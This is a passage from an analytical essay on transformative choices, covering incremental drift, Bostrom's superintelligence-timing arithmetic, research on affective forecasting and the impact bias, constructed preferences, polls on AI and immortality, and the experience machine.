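Ullmann-Margalit recognized that people can also slide into a new life by small steps, which she called drifting. Drifters know they are making decisions but don't notice that any of them is big. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, whom she quotes, describe people who ended up locked into a career or a marriage without having definitely decided on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about love. Neither having coffee with someone nor the dinner that follows transforms anyone, but after thirty years together both people are different.

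A staged programme could drift too. If each stage left the country 95% as able to go back as it was before, twenty stages would leave it only 36% as able as at the start (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and nobody would have voted for that loss. The visiting academic could drift in a subtler way. Ullmann-Margalit expects the final decision to no longer seem big after the trial year. That may be because the academic now knows the country, or because the year has already turned them into someone who belongs there.

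The economist Robin Hanson argues in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021) that whole societies drift all the time, as people's correlated small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. He thinks preventing this for centuries would take something close to a world government. He also warns that people might come to see a static world of debate as ideal, and that if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

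One reader replying in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* suggested allowing changes that are very hard to reverse and forbidding only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Another answered that if cost doesn't matter, almost nothing short of extinction is irreversible. A third doubted that anyone would fund research on Alzheimer's disease and senolytics (drugs that clear out aged cells) while banning everything that extends life past 120 until philosophers had finished deliberating.

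Hanson seems right about a pause that lasts for centuries and covers everything. For a single programme, a government can do better by stating how much loss it will accept. Sunstein discusses smokers, who may find each cigarette worth having even though the habit harms them. They may protect themselves with a rule, such as smoking only after dinner. The five-year limit for refilling essential jobs works the same way, because it measures every step against the starting point instead of the previous step. Regions where people still work should also vote on whether to continue, since the trials have changed their residents less.

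Such rules make the objection much weaker against planned change, but it still applies where nobody is in charge of the stages. If companies replace workers one job at a time, a country could reach the stage in the fourth row of the table without having agreed to the one in the first.

### Choices with no small version

Ullmann-Margalit admits that some big decisions can't be broken into small steps. Nobody can become a parent temporarily, and a single dose of psilocybin can change a person's values.

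In other cases people wrongly assume that staying as they are, which feels cautious, is the option they can undo. If the life-extending treatment slows ageing but can't reverse it, the woman of sixty can stop the injections whenever she likes, but she can't undo the ageing that happens without them. As long as stopping is safe, accepting the first injection keeps more options open than refusing it.

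People can limit the harm from a choice even when they can't undo it. Research on how people make transformative choices, reported by Neuroscience News, distinguishes "testing the waters" by taking small, reversible steps from "hedge clipping", or moving forward while reducing exposure to harm. To reduce that exposure, someone emigrating might arrange housing before they leave.

Superintelligence is the hardest case, because a failed launch could kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that in many scenarios developers should build a capable system quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully, because safety researchers would learn fastest with the real system to study. In one of his models, the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%, and the system's chance of failing a safety test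 equals its risk. If we ignore any safety improvements between tests, passing one test lowers the average risk to about 20%, and passing a second lowers it to about 12%.

Such tests make the launch less dangerous but don't make it reversible, and a 12% chance of killing everyone is not a small step. They also don't show whether people would like the world that followed a successful launch, so this objection still holds. For a choice that can't be undone, the view supports, at most, waiting while there is still something to learn.

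### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, Bostrom points out, or some 62 million a year, and superintelligence might save many of them. He supposes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching now gives people a longer expected life than never launching if

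(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, *x* would have to be below a third. When Bostrom allows for safety research to reduce the risk over time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, but usually for months or a few years.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models cover only people who already exist and don't by themselves imply any policy. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and that allowing for this somewhat lengthens the waits in his models.

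The simple calculation also assumes that a year of life at 900 is worth as much as a year at 40, which is the kind of value Paul says nobody can know. If such years were worth only a tenth as much, the threshold would still be about 71%, so the argument doesn't depend on much optimism about very long lives. Its bigger weakness as a guide to consent is that a launch exposes everyone to the risk, including a healthy 20-year-old who would rather wait ten years for better odds.

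As Bostrom says, the old and the sick lose most from delay. A staged programme can help them when some people can receive the outcome before others. Ninety-year-olds could have the first injections of a life-extending treatment, at a risk that would be unreasonable for the young, and people who hate their jobs could be the first to give them up. But nobody can launch a superintelligence only for people over ninety, so the harm from waiting is hardest to avoid in the cases that also can't be undone.

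Even where a change can be made in stages, waiting can do harm. Sunstein calls small steps a big, if temporary, decision in favour of the status quo, which may be unjust. Bostrom warns that a pause can become a permanent ban, and that pausing too early can make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. He prefers a policy that responds to evidence over a fixed date, so that good test results bring a launch forward and bad ones delay it. The paid-work programme would likewise need a rule for going ahead as well as rules for stopping. Its first three stages take 17 years, so a warehouse worker who is 50 when they begin would be 67 before the country voted.

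## How well people predict their reactions to unfamiliar outcomes

Whether 17 years is too long for the 50-year-old warehouse worker to wait depends on how much better his life would be without the warehouse, which he can only guess. Psychologists call predicting how one will feel after a future event "affective forecasting". The six views start to differ on this point. Following what people say now makes most sense if their forecasts are accurate, but Paul thinks that for some experiences nobody can make a useful forecast. Most studies concern fairly ordinary events, such as elections and exams, but they are still relevant because people who misjudge how an election will affect them are unlikely to predict their reaction to a 150-year life any better.

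### Tenure, break-ups and elections

Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues published the best-known tests of how well people predict their feelings in 1998. In one, assistant professors predicted how happy they would be after winning or losing their bid for tenure, a permanent post. People who had already been through the decision reported that it affected their happiness much less than the assistant professors expected. Other tests covered romantic break-ups and an election. Psychologists now call this pattern the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings.

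In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) later calculated the size of these overestimates using Hedges's *g*, which divides the gap between predicted and actual feelings by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The value was 0.69 for the tenure study and 0.67 for the election study. If feelings follow a bell curve, the average forecast in these two studies was more extreme than about three quarters of the actual reactions. The value for the break-up study was −0.10, which is close to zero, although Gilbert's team had reported an overestimate in that study too.

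Psychologists usually give two reasons why people overestimate how much an event will affect their happiness. One is focalism, in which people concentrate on the event and forget everything else that will be going on. College football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, partly because they expected to think about the game more than they did. They overestimated less if they first considered how they would spend the following days. The other reason is immune neglect, the tendency to overlook one's own ability to cope. People explain a setback to themselves, find something good in it and get used to it, usually without having expected to.

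When people compare two futures, they also tend to focus on whatever differs most. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches well-being, describes students who were about to be randomly assigned to dormitories. They expected the buildings, which varied a lot, to affect their happiness more than the social life, which varied less, even though they said social life mattered more. Voters comparing a country with paid work to one without it could similarly think mostly about free time and money and hardly about their marriages.

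### Whether the questions create the bias

Levine and colleagues suspected that the usual method inflates the bias. Researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Afterwards, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. But someone who has just imagined losing an election may take the first question to mean how they will feel when they think about the loss, so their prediction and their later report would describe different feelings.

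To test this, Levine and colleagues surveyed 439 students in California, Texas and Washington, DC, three weeks before the 2008 presidential election. They analysed the answers of the 394 who preferred Barack Obama (238) or John McCain (156). The students imagined that Obama had won a few days earlier. On a scale from 1 to 9, half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his election. One to three days after Obama won, the researchers asked half of each group how happy they felt in general and the other half how happy they felt about his election.

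The wording made no difference to the predictions. Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 on average and McCain's about 3, whichever question they answered. What the researchers asked afterwards made a large difference:

| Question after the election | Obama supporters | McCain supporters | Correlation between prediction and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| How happy are you in general? | Less happy than predicted (*g* = 0.48) | Much happier than predicted (*g* = 1.44) | 0.30 |
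| How happy are you about the result? | Slightly happier than predicted (*g* = 0.17) | About as unhappy as predicted (*g* = 0.05) | 0.89 |

The students accurately predicted how they would feel about the result. They misjudged only how much it would affect their happiness in general, and some may not have realized they were being asked about that. When 99 other students predicted how happy they would feel in general after a future election, at least three quarters said they had thought the question was about the election.

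Levine and colleagues then tried to clear up the misunderstanding. Students predicted their general happiness after an exam, but some first answered two extra questions about how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Most students got a lower grade than they expected. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.94 points with the usual question alone and 0.63 points with the extra ones. So confusion about the question seems to have caused much of the error, though not all of it.

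Their meta-analysis of 84 studies, with 9,870 participants, found the same pattern. The overestimate was large (0.80) when researchers asked about feelings in general after a delay. It was 0.37 when they asked about feelings about the event after a delay, 0.16 when they asked about general feelings immediately after the event, and −0.01 when they asked about feelings about the event immediately after it. The last three figures did not differ significantly from zero.

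### The 2013 exchange

Wilson and Gilbert replied that the impact bias is real. *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013) reports their objection that the meta-analysis left out some studies and miscoded others. Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that misreading the question could itself be a symptom of focalism, since people who expect an event to matter a lot will think of little else.

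Levine and colleagues checked this second objection against their data. Students who rated the election as more important were not significantly more likely to misread the question.

The dispute over coding was partly about what counts as "immediately". In one of Gilbert's studies, people read about a child's death and answered a few questions about how well written the story was before saying how they felt. Wilson and Gilbert thought these readers must still have been thinking about the child. In a similar experiment by Levine and colleagues, people's predictions of how bad they would feel averaged 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Readers who reported their feelings straight away averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Those who first answered questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. This supports Levine's coding,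 but it also shows that a feeling can fade quickly once attention moves elsewhere, which is roughly what Gilbert and Wilson had argued.

Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raise the overestimate for questions about the event from 0.37 to 0.53 after a delay, and from −0.01 to as much as 0.50 immediately afterwards. Levine and colleagues dispute many of these corrections, and each figure comes from only seven studies. Levine and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence because participants answered both questions about the same event. Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their lives in general.

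That is the error that matters for the referendum, because *v* in the earlier calculations stood for the value of a whole life without paid work, not for how people would feel when a pollster reminded them of the policy. Levine and colleagues argue that feelings about events matter for decisions too. Years after a child's death, parents may feel intense grief only on the rare occasions when they think about it, but they still have good reason to protect their other children. A former nurse might grieve whenever she passes the hospital, just as she had predicted, yet be as cheerful as ever on most days, so her average mood would hardly reflect the grief.

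### Later elections and ordinary days

Later research has mostly found errors that depend on the person, the event and the length of time. The Christian Science Monitor's *People are bad at predicting their emotions* describes a 2019 study by Heather Lench, one of Levine's co-authors. People accurately predicted how intense their feelings about elections and exams would be, but were worse at predicting how those feelings would change over time. *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results* (Dolan, 2024) reports that voters generally overestimated their reactions to the election, but that Trump supporters with especially negative beliefs about Joe Biden felt more strongly than they had predicted.

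People also overlook their own personalities when they predict how they will feel. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Neglect Who They Really Are When Predicting Their Own Future Happiness* describes a study of the 2008 election in which cheerful Obama supporters and neurotic ones predicted that his victory would make them equally happy. The day after he won, the neurotic supporters were still relatively gloomy. A gloomy man who expects early retirement to transform his mood may be making the same mistake.

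People forecast their everyday feelings more accurately. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 209 adults in eastern Australia rated their feelings from 0 to 100 up to nine times a day for a week, and predicted each evening how they would feel the next day. They overestimated their next-day positive feelings by only two or three points. Their forecasts for the whole week were less accurate. On average, they expected their negative feelings to be about 40, but their ratings during the week averaged about 24. At the end of the week they remembered them as 32, which was also too high. Since the error grew this much between a day and a week, there is little reason to trust a forecast about the next forty years.

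*Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (Stavrova et al., 2026) found lasting changes among 623 Americans followed from three weeks before the vote to 16 weeks after it. By the end, the life satisfaction of people who had voted for a losing candidate was still about 0.16 standard deviations below where it had started. Their trust in institutions had fallen by 0.78 standard deviations and was still falling. Trump voters' life satisfaction returned to its starting point within about a month, but their trust in institutions ended up 0.75 standard deviations higher, so they went from trusting institutions less than the other group to trusting them more.

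A voter who correctly predicted that her mood would mostly recover could therefore have missed the larger change in how she saw the country. *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) examines people's forecasts of changes in their enduring traits as well as in their feelings. Forecasts about traits matter more for transformative experiences, because they concern what the person judging the outcome will be like. Forecasts over several years also need more study. Dore (2016), who drew on ten years of data about Americans' reactions to September 11, noted that nobody had yet measured the accuracy of such long forecasts for an event of continuing national importance.

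### Illness, disability and what a "seven" means

Serious illness is closer to an unfamiliar outcome, because most healthy people have never lived with it and it can change almost every hour of the day. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study of patients on dialysis for kidney failure. Their average mood was 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.8 for healthy people. Healthy people predicted that their own mood on dialysis would be −0.4. The patients also overestimated how good they would feel if they were healthy, predicting a mood of 1.2. In another study, people with conditions such as diabetes or epilepsy rated their happiness at 5.9 out of 9, close to healthy people's 6.3, but healthy people had guessed 3.9.

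One explanation is that people asked about being blind imagine going blind. They picture the terrible first week rather than an ordinary afternoon ten years later. Voters could likewise picture the farewell party on their last day at work rather than an ordinary Monday at home years later.

Sceptics reply that patients may use the scale differently from healthy people. A dialysis patient who calls her mood good may mean good for someone on dialysis. Suppose she rates her life 7 out of 10, where 10 is the best life she now thinks possible for her. If a healthy person would rate that best life 7, her own life would be about a 5 on the healthy person's scale. Healthy people who predicted a low rating would then have been right about her life and wrong only about the number she would give.

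Research on kidney transplants gives the sceptics some support. Patients expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 within a year, and afterwards they reported a rise of 15. They overestimated the change, as people usually do, but 15 points is still a large gain for people who had supposedly adapted to being ill. They also remembered their lives before the operation as much worse than they had rated them at the time. Perhaps they misremembered, or perhaps they learned from recovering what a good score should mean, and their earlier ratings had been too high.

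The dialysis patients, however, reported their mood repeatedly during the day, and someone asked whether she feels pleasant right now has less reason to compare herself with other patients. Researchers can also avoid scales by asking about trade-offs. If a patient with 20 years left would give up 5 of them to be healthy, she values a year of her present life at 15/20, or 0.75, of a healthy year. But her answer depends on how well she can imagine being healthy, which the dialysis patients seemed to get wrong. The gap between patients and healthy people is probably due partly to real adaptation and partly to how people use rating scales, and the proportions may vary by condition.

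The institute cites evidence that people adapt better to an acute physical disability such as paraplegia than to depression, while most people expect the reverse. It suggests that people stop thinking constantly about many disabilities, whereas low mood is by nature often on their minds. For a country without paid work, this is a reason to worry less about lost job titles, which people may soon stop thinking about, and more about loneliness, which they may feel every day.

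### Lottery winners

Winning the lottery is about as close as most people could come to an income without work. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* points out that people who imagine winning think of freedom and forget about taxes and relatives who want money. In 1978, Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 winners were hardly happier than 22 people who had not won, with averages of 4.0 and 3.8 out of 5.

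That study was too small to show that money makes no difference. If ratings had a standard deviation of one point, comparing two groups of 22 would give a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way, so the winners could have been almost 0.8 points happier. In a much larger Swedish study from 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference did not seem to fade. The effects on their happiness and mental health were smaller.

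A permanent change in income can make a permanent difference, at least to how people judge their lives on reflection. But the lottery winners were also richer than their neighbours, and those who gave up work could still visit friends who had jobs, and a guaranteed income for everyone would offer neither.

### Why a stranger's report can beat imagination

In 2009, Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues reported a simple way to improve people's forecasts of their own reactions, which is to tell them how someone else reacted. In one experiment, 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile of him, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's errors were about half as large. A similar experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would react to a classmate's evaluation of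 them, found the same. Yet most people thought that information about the event would be the better guide.

A simple model shows why the stranger did so well. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of people's reactions to an outcome, and suppose that someone predicts their own reaction from the average of *n* reports. Let *k* be any systematic difference between the situation in the reports and the one they will face. The typical error is then

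√(*σ*²(1 + 1/*n*) + *k*²)

Suppose *σ* is 10 and the situations are the same, so *k* is 0. One report then has a typical error of about 14, and 25 reports reduce it to about 10. If imagination overestimates by 20 and also has a random error of 10, its typical error is √(20² + 10²), or about 22. Even a single stranger's report is more accurate in this example, because the stranger has been through the whole experience, including the parts that people don't think to imagine.

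Other people's reports predict reactions better than imagination only when somebody has experienced the outcome. Nobody can report on living in a country without paid work. The nearest reports come from early retirees, lottery winners and the long-term unemployed, all of whom live among people with jobs. If that difference amounts to 20 points, 10,000 reports still give a typical error of about 22 points, which is no better than imagination. Collecting a million more would not help, because more reports do not reduce the difference.

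Reports also help less when people's reactions vary widely, especially if the reader might belong to one of Moss's exceptional groups. People who have gone through a transformation, like the contented vampires, can report only how it feels to someone it has already changed.

### What the evidence does for each view

The impact bias does most harm when people compare something familiar with something unfamiliar, as the referendum asks them to do, because they may exaggerate one reaction more than the other. In the earlier calculation, the plan has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of collapsing, and the present is set at 0. A voter who puts success at 30 and collapse at −40 gets 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 40 = 9 and votes yes. If both reactions turn out to be half as strong, the plan is worth 4.5 and she should still vote yes. But she may know what losing an income is like and have only imagined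 a life without work. If she is right about the −40 but success turns out to be worth 15 instead of 30, the plan is worth 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 40 = −1.5 and she should vote no.

According to the Happier Lives Institute, people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, and go wrong mainly over how strongly and for how long. These errors weaken the case for treating what people say now as a forecast. They don't affect Akhlaghi's argument, since a right to find out who one will become doesn't depend on guessing correctly. They also support Paul less than they might seem to, because people's accuracy about good and bad fits Sharadin's view that a prospective parent can often predict the direction of their reaction. But researchers have tested this accuracy on exams, elections and illnesses, whose general character people know, and not on anything like Mary's first sight of red.

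In theory, idealized preferences benefit the most, because an AI system could correct an error with a known direction. It would have to be cautious, though. Scaling down everyone's predicted distress would have been wrong for the Trump supporters who felt worse than they expected, and nobody knows the right adjustment for an unprecedented outcome. A company could also use the impact bias to dismiss any objection to its plans by telling people they would get used to them. Pettigrew's method needs a score from the later self, and the nurse would do better to ask people already living in the town than to imagine it. The dispute over scales then affects the method, because her sums assume that a resident's 9 means the same as hers.

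A deliberative poll could easily apply some of this research. Before the second survey, participants could write an hour-by-hour description of an ordinary weekday in a country without paid work, much as the football fans considered their coming week. Organizers would also have to show participants that other people's reports are useful, because the speed-dating study suggests participants would prefer a briefing.

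Trials avoid some of these problems because residents of a test town can judge it from experience instead of predicting how they would feel. However, a study cited by the Happier Lives Institute complicates the use of trials. It found that people with an ostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, were less satisfied with their lives if it could later be reversed, perhaps because people adapt better to what they can't change. Residents who can leave a test town might therefore be less content than citizens of a country where the same arrangement is permanent. That would make the trial look worse than the permanent arrangement, but it would be a poor reason to stop residents from leaving, since contentment that comes from having no alternative is like that of Elster's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

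A better study would follow people through a large and lasting change, such as the first stage of the paid-work programme could provide. Before the 2,000 volunteers stopped working, researchers would ask them to predict how they would feel about not working, how they would feel in general and what they would care about after two years. The first two would be separate questions, as Levine's exam study suggests. Researchers would then record people's moods by phone at random moments and measure satisfaction and trade-offs every six months, to avoid relying on memory or a single scale. Volunteers not selected in the draw would answer the same questions.

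The second intake could test how well other people's reports help volunteers predict their own reactions. Half would read a briefing before making their predictions, and half would read only what members of the first intake had said. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two groups requires about 16/*d*² people in each, where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would therefore require about 400 people in each half. The study would show whether people mispredict their reactions to a whole way of life as they do their reactions to elections, and whether reports from one group of volunteers help the next. Researchers would have to wait for the towns in the second stage to learn whether such reports help people who would never volunteer.

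## Whether people have preferences about such futures before they are asked

People might know whether they want to give up paid work even if they mispredict how they would feel without it, but some psychologists doubt that they know this before someone asks. If people make up their preferences while answering, the results of a government poll about an unfamiliar outcome may depend mostly on how the questionnaire is written.

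In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of preferences. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says they are nothing until he calls them. Similarly, people might have preferences that they report with some error, have preferences that they simply know, or form preferences only when asked. Slovic thinks the research mostly supports the third view.

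### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1973, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- Safe bet: an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24
- Long shot: a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5

The safe bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet asked more for the long shot.

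Someone with these preferences can lose money without playing either bet. Say a gambler prices the long shot at 15 chips and the safe bet at 9, but would choose the safe bet over the long shot. A dealer sells him the long shot for 15, gives him the safe bet in exchange for it, and then buys the safe bet back for 9. The gambler is now 6 chips poorer and has no bet.

Slovic explains that people naming a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets look mainly at the odds. When the prizes had no stated dollar value, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with better incentives and controls, but they found the reversals too. Other economists eliminated them in markets where people traded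 repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money for being inconsistent.

A national vote on paid work gives voters none of that practice. Their answers also depend on whether the government asks for a choice or a price. "What income would you need to stop working?" draws attention to money, while a yes-or-no question about a country without jobs may draw attention to boredom or status. The same voter could therefore sincerely name a modest price and still vote against a country without jobs.

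### How a number can turn a chore into a treat

People seem to work out more than prices on the spot. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) tested whether students knew if they would like an event at all. A professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read his class a minute of Walt Whitman and announced a 15-minute reading. Students whose social security number ended in an odd digit said whether they would attend if he paid them that many dollars. The others said whether they would pay that many dollars to attend. Both questions were on the same sheet, so everyone could see that the assignment was arbitrary.

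All the students then said whether they would go if it were free. Of the 35 who had first considered paying, 49% said they would, compared with 9% of the 46 who had first considered being paid.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then asked the students for the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball, so they apparently knew which product they preferred without knowing what either was worth to them.

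Later tests found weaker effects. In another of the original experiments, students demanded about 50% more to listen to an annoying noise if they had first considered a payment of 50 cents instead of 10. A replication found a difference of about 29%, according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods. In a separate large experiment on selling a bottle of wine, the anchor made no difference. Irrelevant numbers can influence what people say they want, but the effects will probably be smaller than the one for the keyboard.

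Ariely and colleagues expect preferences to be more arbitrary when an experience is ambiguous or mixes good and bad, as marriage, emigration and jobs do. A life without paid work mixes good and bad more than most experiences. Voters might reliably rank a generous guaranteed income above a small one and still have no settled view on whether either is better than working. In the earlier calculations, they could say which of two plans has the higher *v* without knowing whether either plan's *v* is above zero.

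A preference that someone forms while answering a poll can still be useful, as long as different reasonable ways of asking lead that person to the same answer. Similarly, few people know 17 × 24 offhand, but anyone who works it out properly gets 408, whichever method they use.

This also limits what the research implies for individual consent. If the woman of sixty decides about the life-extending treatment while the doctor is talking, she has still decided, and the doctor still needs her permission. The research casts more doubt on claims about what she wanted all along. An AI system that extrapolates her idealized preferences needs a starting point, and if she had no view before she was asked, the system's choice of starting point could determine the result.

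### Polls on immortality, abundance and superintelligence

In 2025, a blogger began paying an online platform to survey Americans about strange futures, a few hundred at a time, and weighted the answers to match the census. The table shows some of the results as percentages. The remaining respondents were unsure or neutral.

| Question | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Would you live forever in perfect health and youth, if you could change your mind? | 66 | 14 |
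| Would the world be better if everyone could work on whatever they liked and live well, with robots doing the rest? | 51 | 25 |
| The same, but magic provides the goods and takes nothing from anyone | 38 | 34 |
| Would it be good if everyone earned ten times as much, after inflation? | 39 | 19 |
| Would you want to be preserved at death, then revived decades later to live forever? | 27 | 46 |
| Is it a good idea to build AI that improves itself? | 12 | 69 |
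| Is it a good idea to build superintelligent AI? | 6 | 75 |

The words "perfect health and youth" account for some of the high support for living forever. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they would have medical treatments to slow ageing and live to at least 120, and only 38% said yes. The blogger's question also concerned the respondent's own life, whereas the questions about abundance concerned everyone's. People may want something for themselves without thinking the world would be better if everybody had it. Support for living forever barely changed when respondents were asked to assume that overpopulation and inequality had been solved, although these were the most common objections.

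The questions about abundance are harder to interpret. The blogger added the magic in case people disliked the robots, but support fell by 13 points. With 300 people in each poll, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 8 points. Perhaps people distrust anything that sounds too good to be true. Perhaps the magic made them think about what would happen next, such as a country full of people with nothing to do. The second reaction could be a firmly held view, but the poll would record both as opposition.

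Disbelief may also affect the answers about living forever. One reader of the results knew people who would say no simply because they think nothing can last forever. Their answer would reflect what they believe is physically possible rather than what they want.

Support was twice as high for self-improving AI (12%) as for superintelligence (6%), although the two should get similar answers because many people expect superintelligence to arrive through self-improvement. If each poll had 300 respondents, that gap is slightly larger than chance would normally produce, but the gap between 75% and 69% is not. Some people probably took "self-improving" to mean something good.

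The Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 poll used very different wording. One option was that superhuman AI should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 64% chose either that or a permanent ban. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible, close to the 6% who called superintelligence a good idea in the blogger's poll. For less powerful "expert-level" AI, 17% wanted it never to be built and 40% wanted development paused until it is proven safe. Many of the 75% who call superintelligence a bad idea may therefore object to building it under present conditions. The institute campaigns for restrictions, but its wording alone is unlikely to explain why so few people are enthusiastic in both polls.

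People's expectations varied more. In the institute's poll, 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. In the blogger's polls, only 25% of respondents in mid-2025, and 35% about half a year later, thought such AI would ever be possible. Asking whether something is possible invites more doubt than asking when it will arrive, which tends to suggest that it will.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that let people agree with opposing statements. It polled 2,519 Americans in October 2025, a few days after the institute's poll ended. Of these, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both, which is consistent. A pollster who asked only one of these questions could report that the public was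 worried or hopeful, depending on which one.

Many of Eom and colleagues' respondents took no side. While 45% agreed that AI would make life better for the average person and 26% disagreed, 29% neither agreed nor disagreed. Similarly, 37% neither agreed nor disagreed that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong. Some of these people may have had balanced views and others no view at all, but the survey recorded both as the same answer.

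### Waking up in the experience machine

Philosophers have been asking people about one unfamiliar future since 1974, when Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. A person inside it might believe they were writing a great poem or falling in love, and would not remember plugging in. Many philosophers took people's refusal to plug in as proof that they care about more than how life feels.

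Most people refuse to enter the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% refused in a test by the philosopher Dan Weijers, and 71% in one by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. But 34% of those who refused in Weijers's test gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as that the machine might break down. Excluding these people, about 78% of the rest still refused, so disbelief explains some of the refusals but not most of them.

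Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine story by telling students that they were already in the machine and could leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose to leave when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when it was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people valued reality above pleasant illusions, far more should have chosen to be the artist. De Brigard thinks many of them wanted to keep the life they knew, whether or not it was real. He also considers aversion to risk in a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

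The samples were small. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, notes that the 13% in the prison version was 3 people out of 24. If the other groups were about that size, the margin of error on the 54% would be around 20 points either way. Weijers also describes Basil Smith's criticism that De Brigard treated relationships unevenly. Anyone who leaves the machine loses all the friends they know, and wanting to keep one's friends isn't a bias.

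Weijers tried to remove the influence of familiarity. In his version, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and participants say which he should choose from now on. Both lives are familiar to Boris, and the participants have no personal stake in the choice. In an early test, 60% said he should connect to the machine, compared with 48% when the story didn't make both lives familiar. Weijers concludes that the least biased version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

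People's answers also depend on the form of the offer. *Nozick’s experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared the machine with less disruptive options, including a pill that gives pleasant experiences, and more people accepted the pills than the machine. An AI company could presumably get more people to accept an altered mind by offering it as a pill.

Together these studies suggest that many people care about reality, but not enough to give the same answer whichever situation they start in. The referendum on paid work could have the same problem. Sixty percent of people might vote to keep paid work today, while sixty percent of their grandchildren, raised without it, might vote against introducing it.

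### Testing for attachment to the present

In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the "reversal test" as a way to detect attachment to the status quo. It applies when someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad. If they think reducing it would also be bad, they seem to think the present amount is about the best possible, and they should explain why. If they can't, they may simply be attached to what they have.

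Suppose the woman of sixty thinks a life of 150 years would be bad for people. She would presumably also object to everyone dying at 60, so she needs a reason to think 85 is about right. She might have a good one, such as that careers, marriages and pensions all assume lives of roughly that length. Bostrom and Ord accept that the difficulty of changing over and the risk of the unknown can justify keeping things as they are, so their test only shifts the burden of proof to her.

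The double reversal test rules out the disruption of change as a reason for preferring the present lifespan. Suppose a new disease makes everyone age faster, and a treatment exactly cancels its effect, so people still live to about 85. Years later the disease disappears, and anyone who keeps taking the treatment will now live to 150. Someone who has said that 150 years is too long is then asked whether everyone should stop the treatment and die at about 85. If she says yes, that suggests a real preference for lives of the present length, but if she says no, she no longer seems to think that 150 years is too long.

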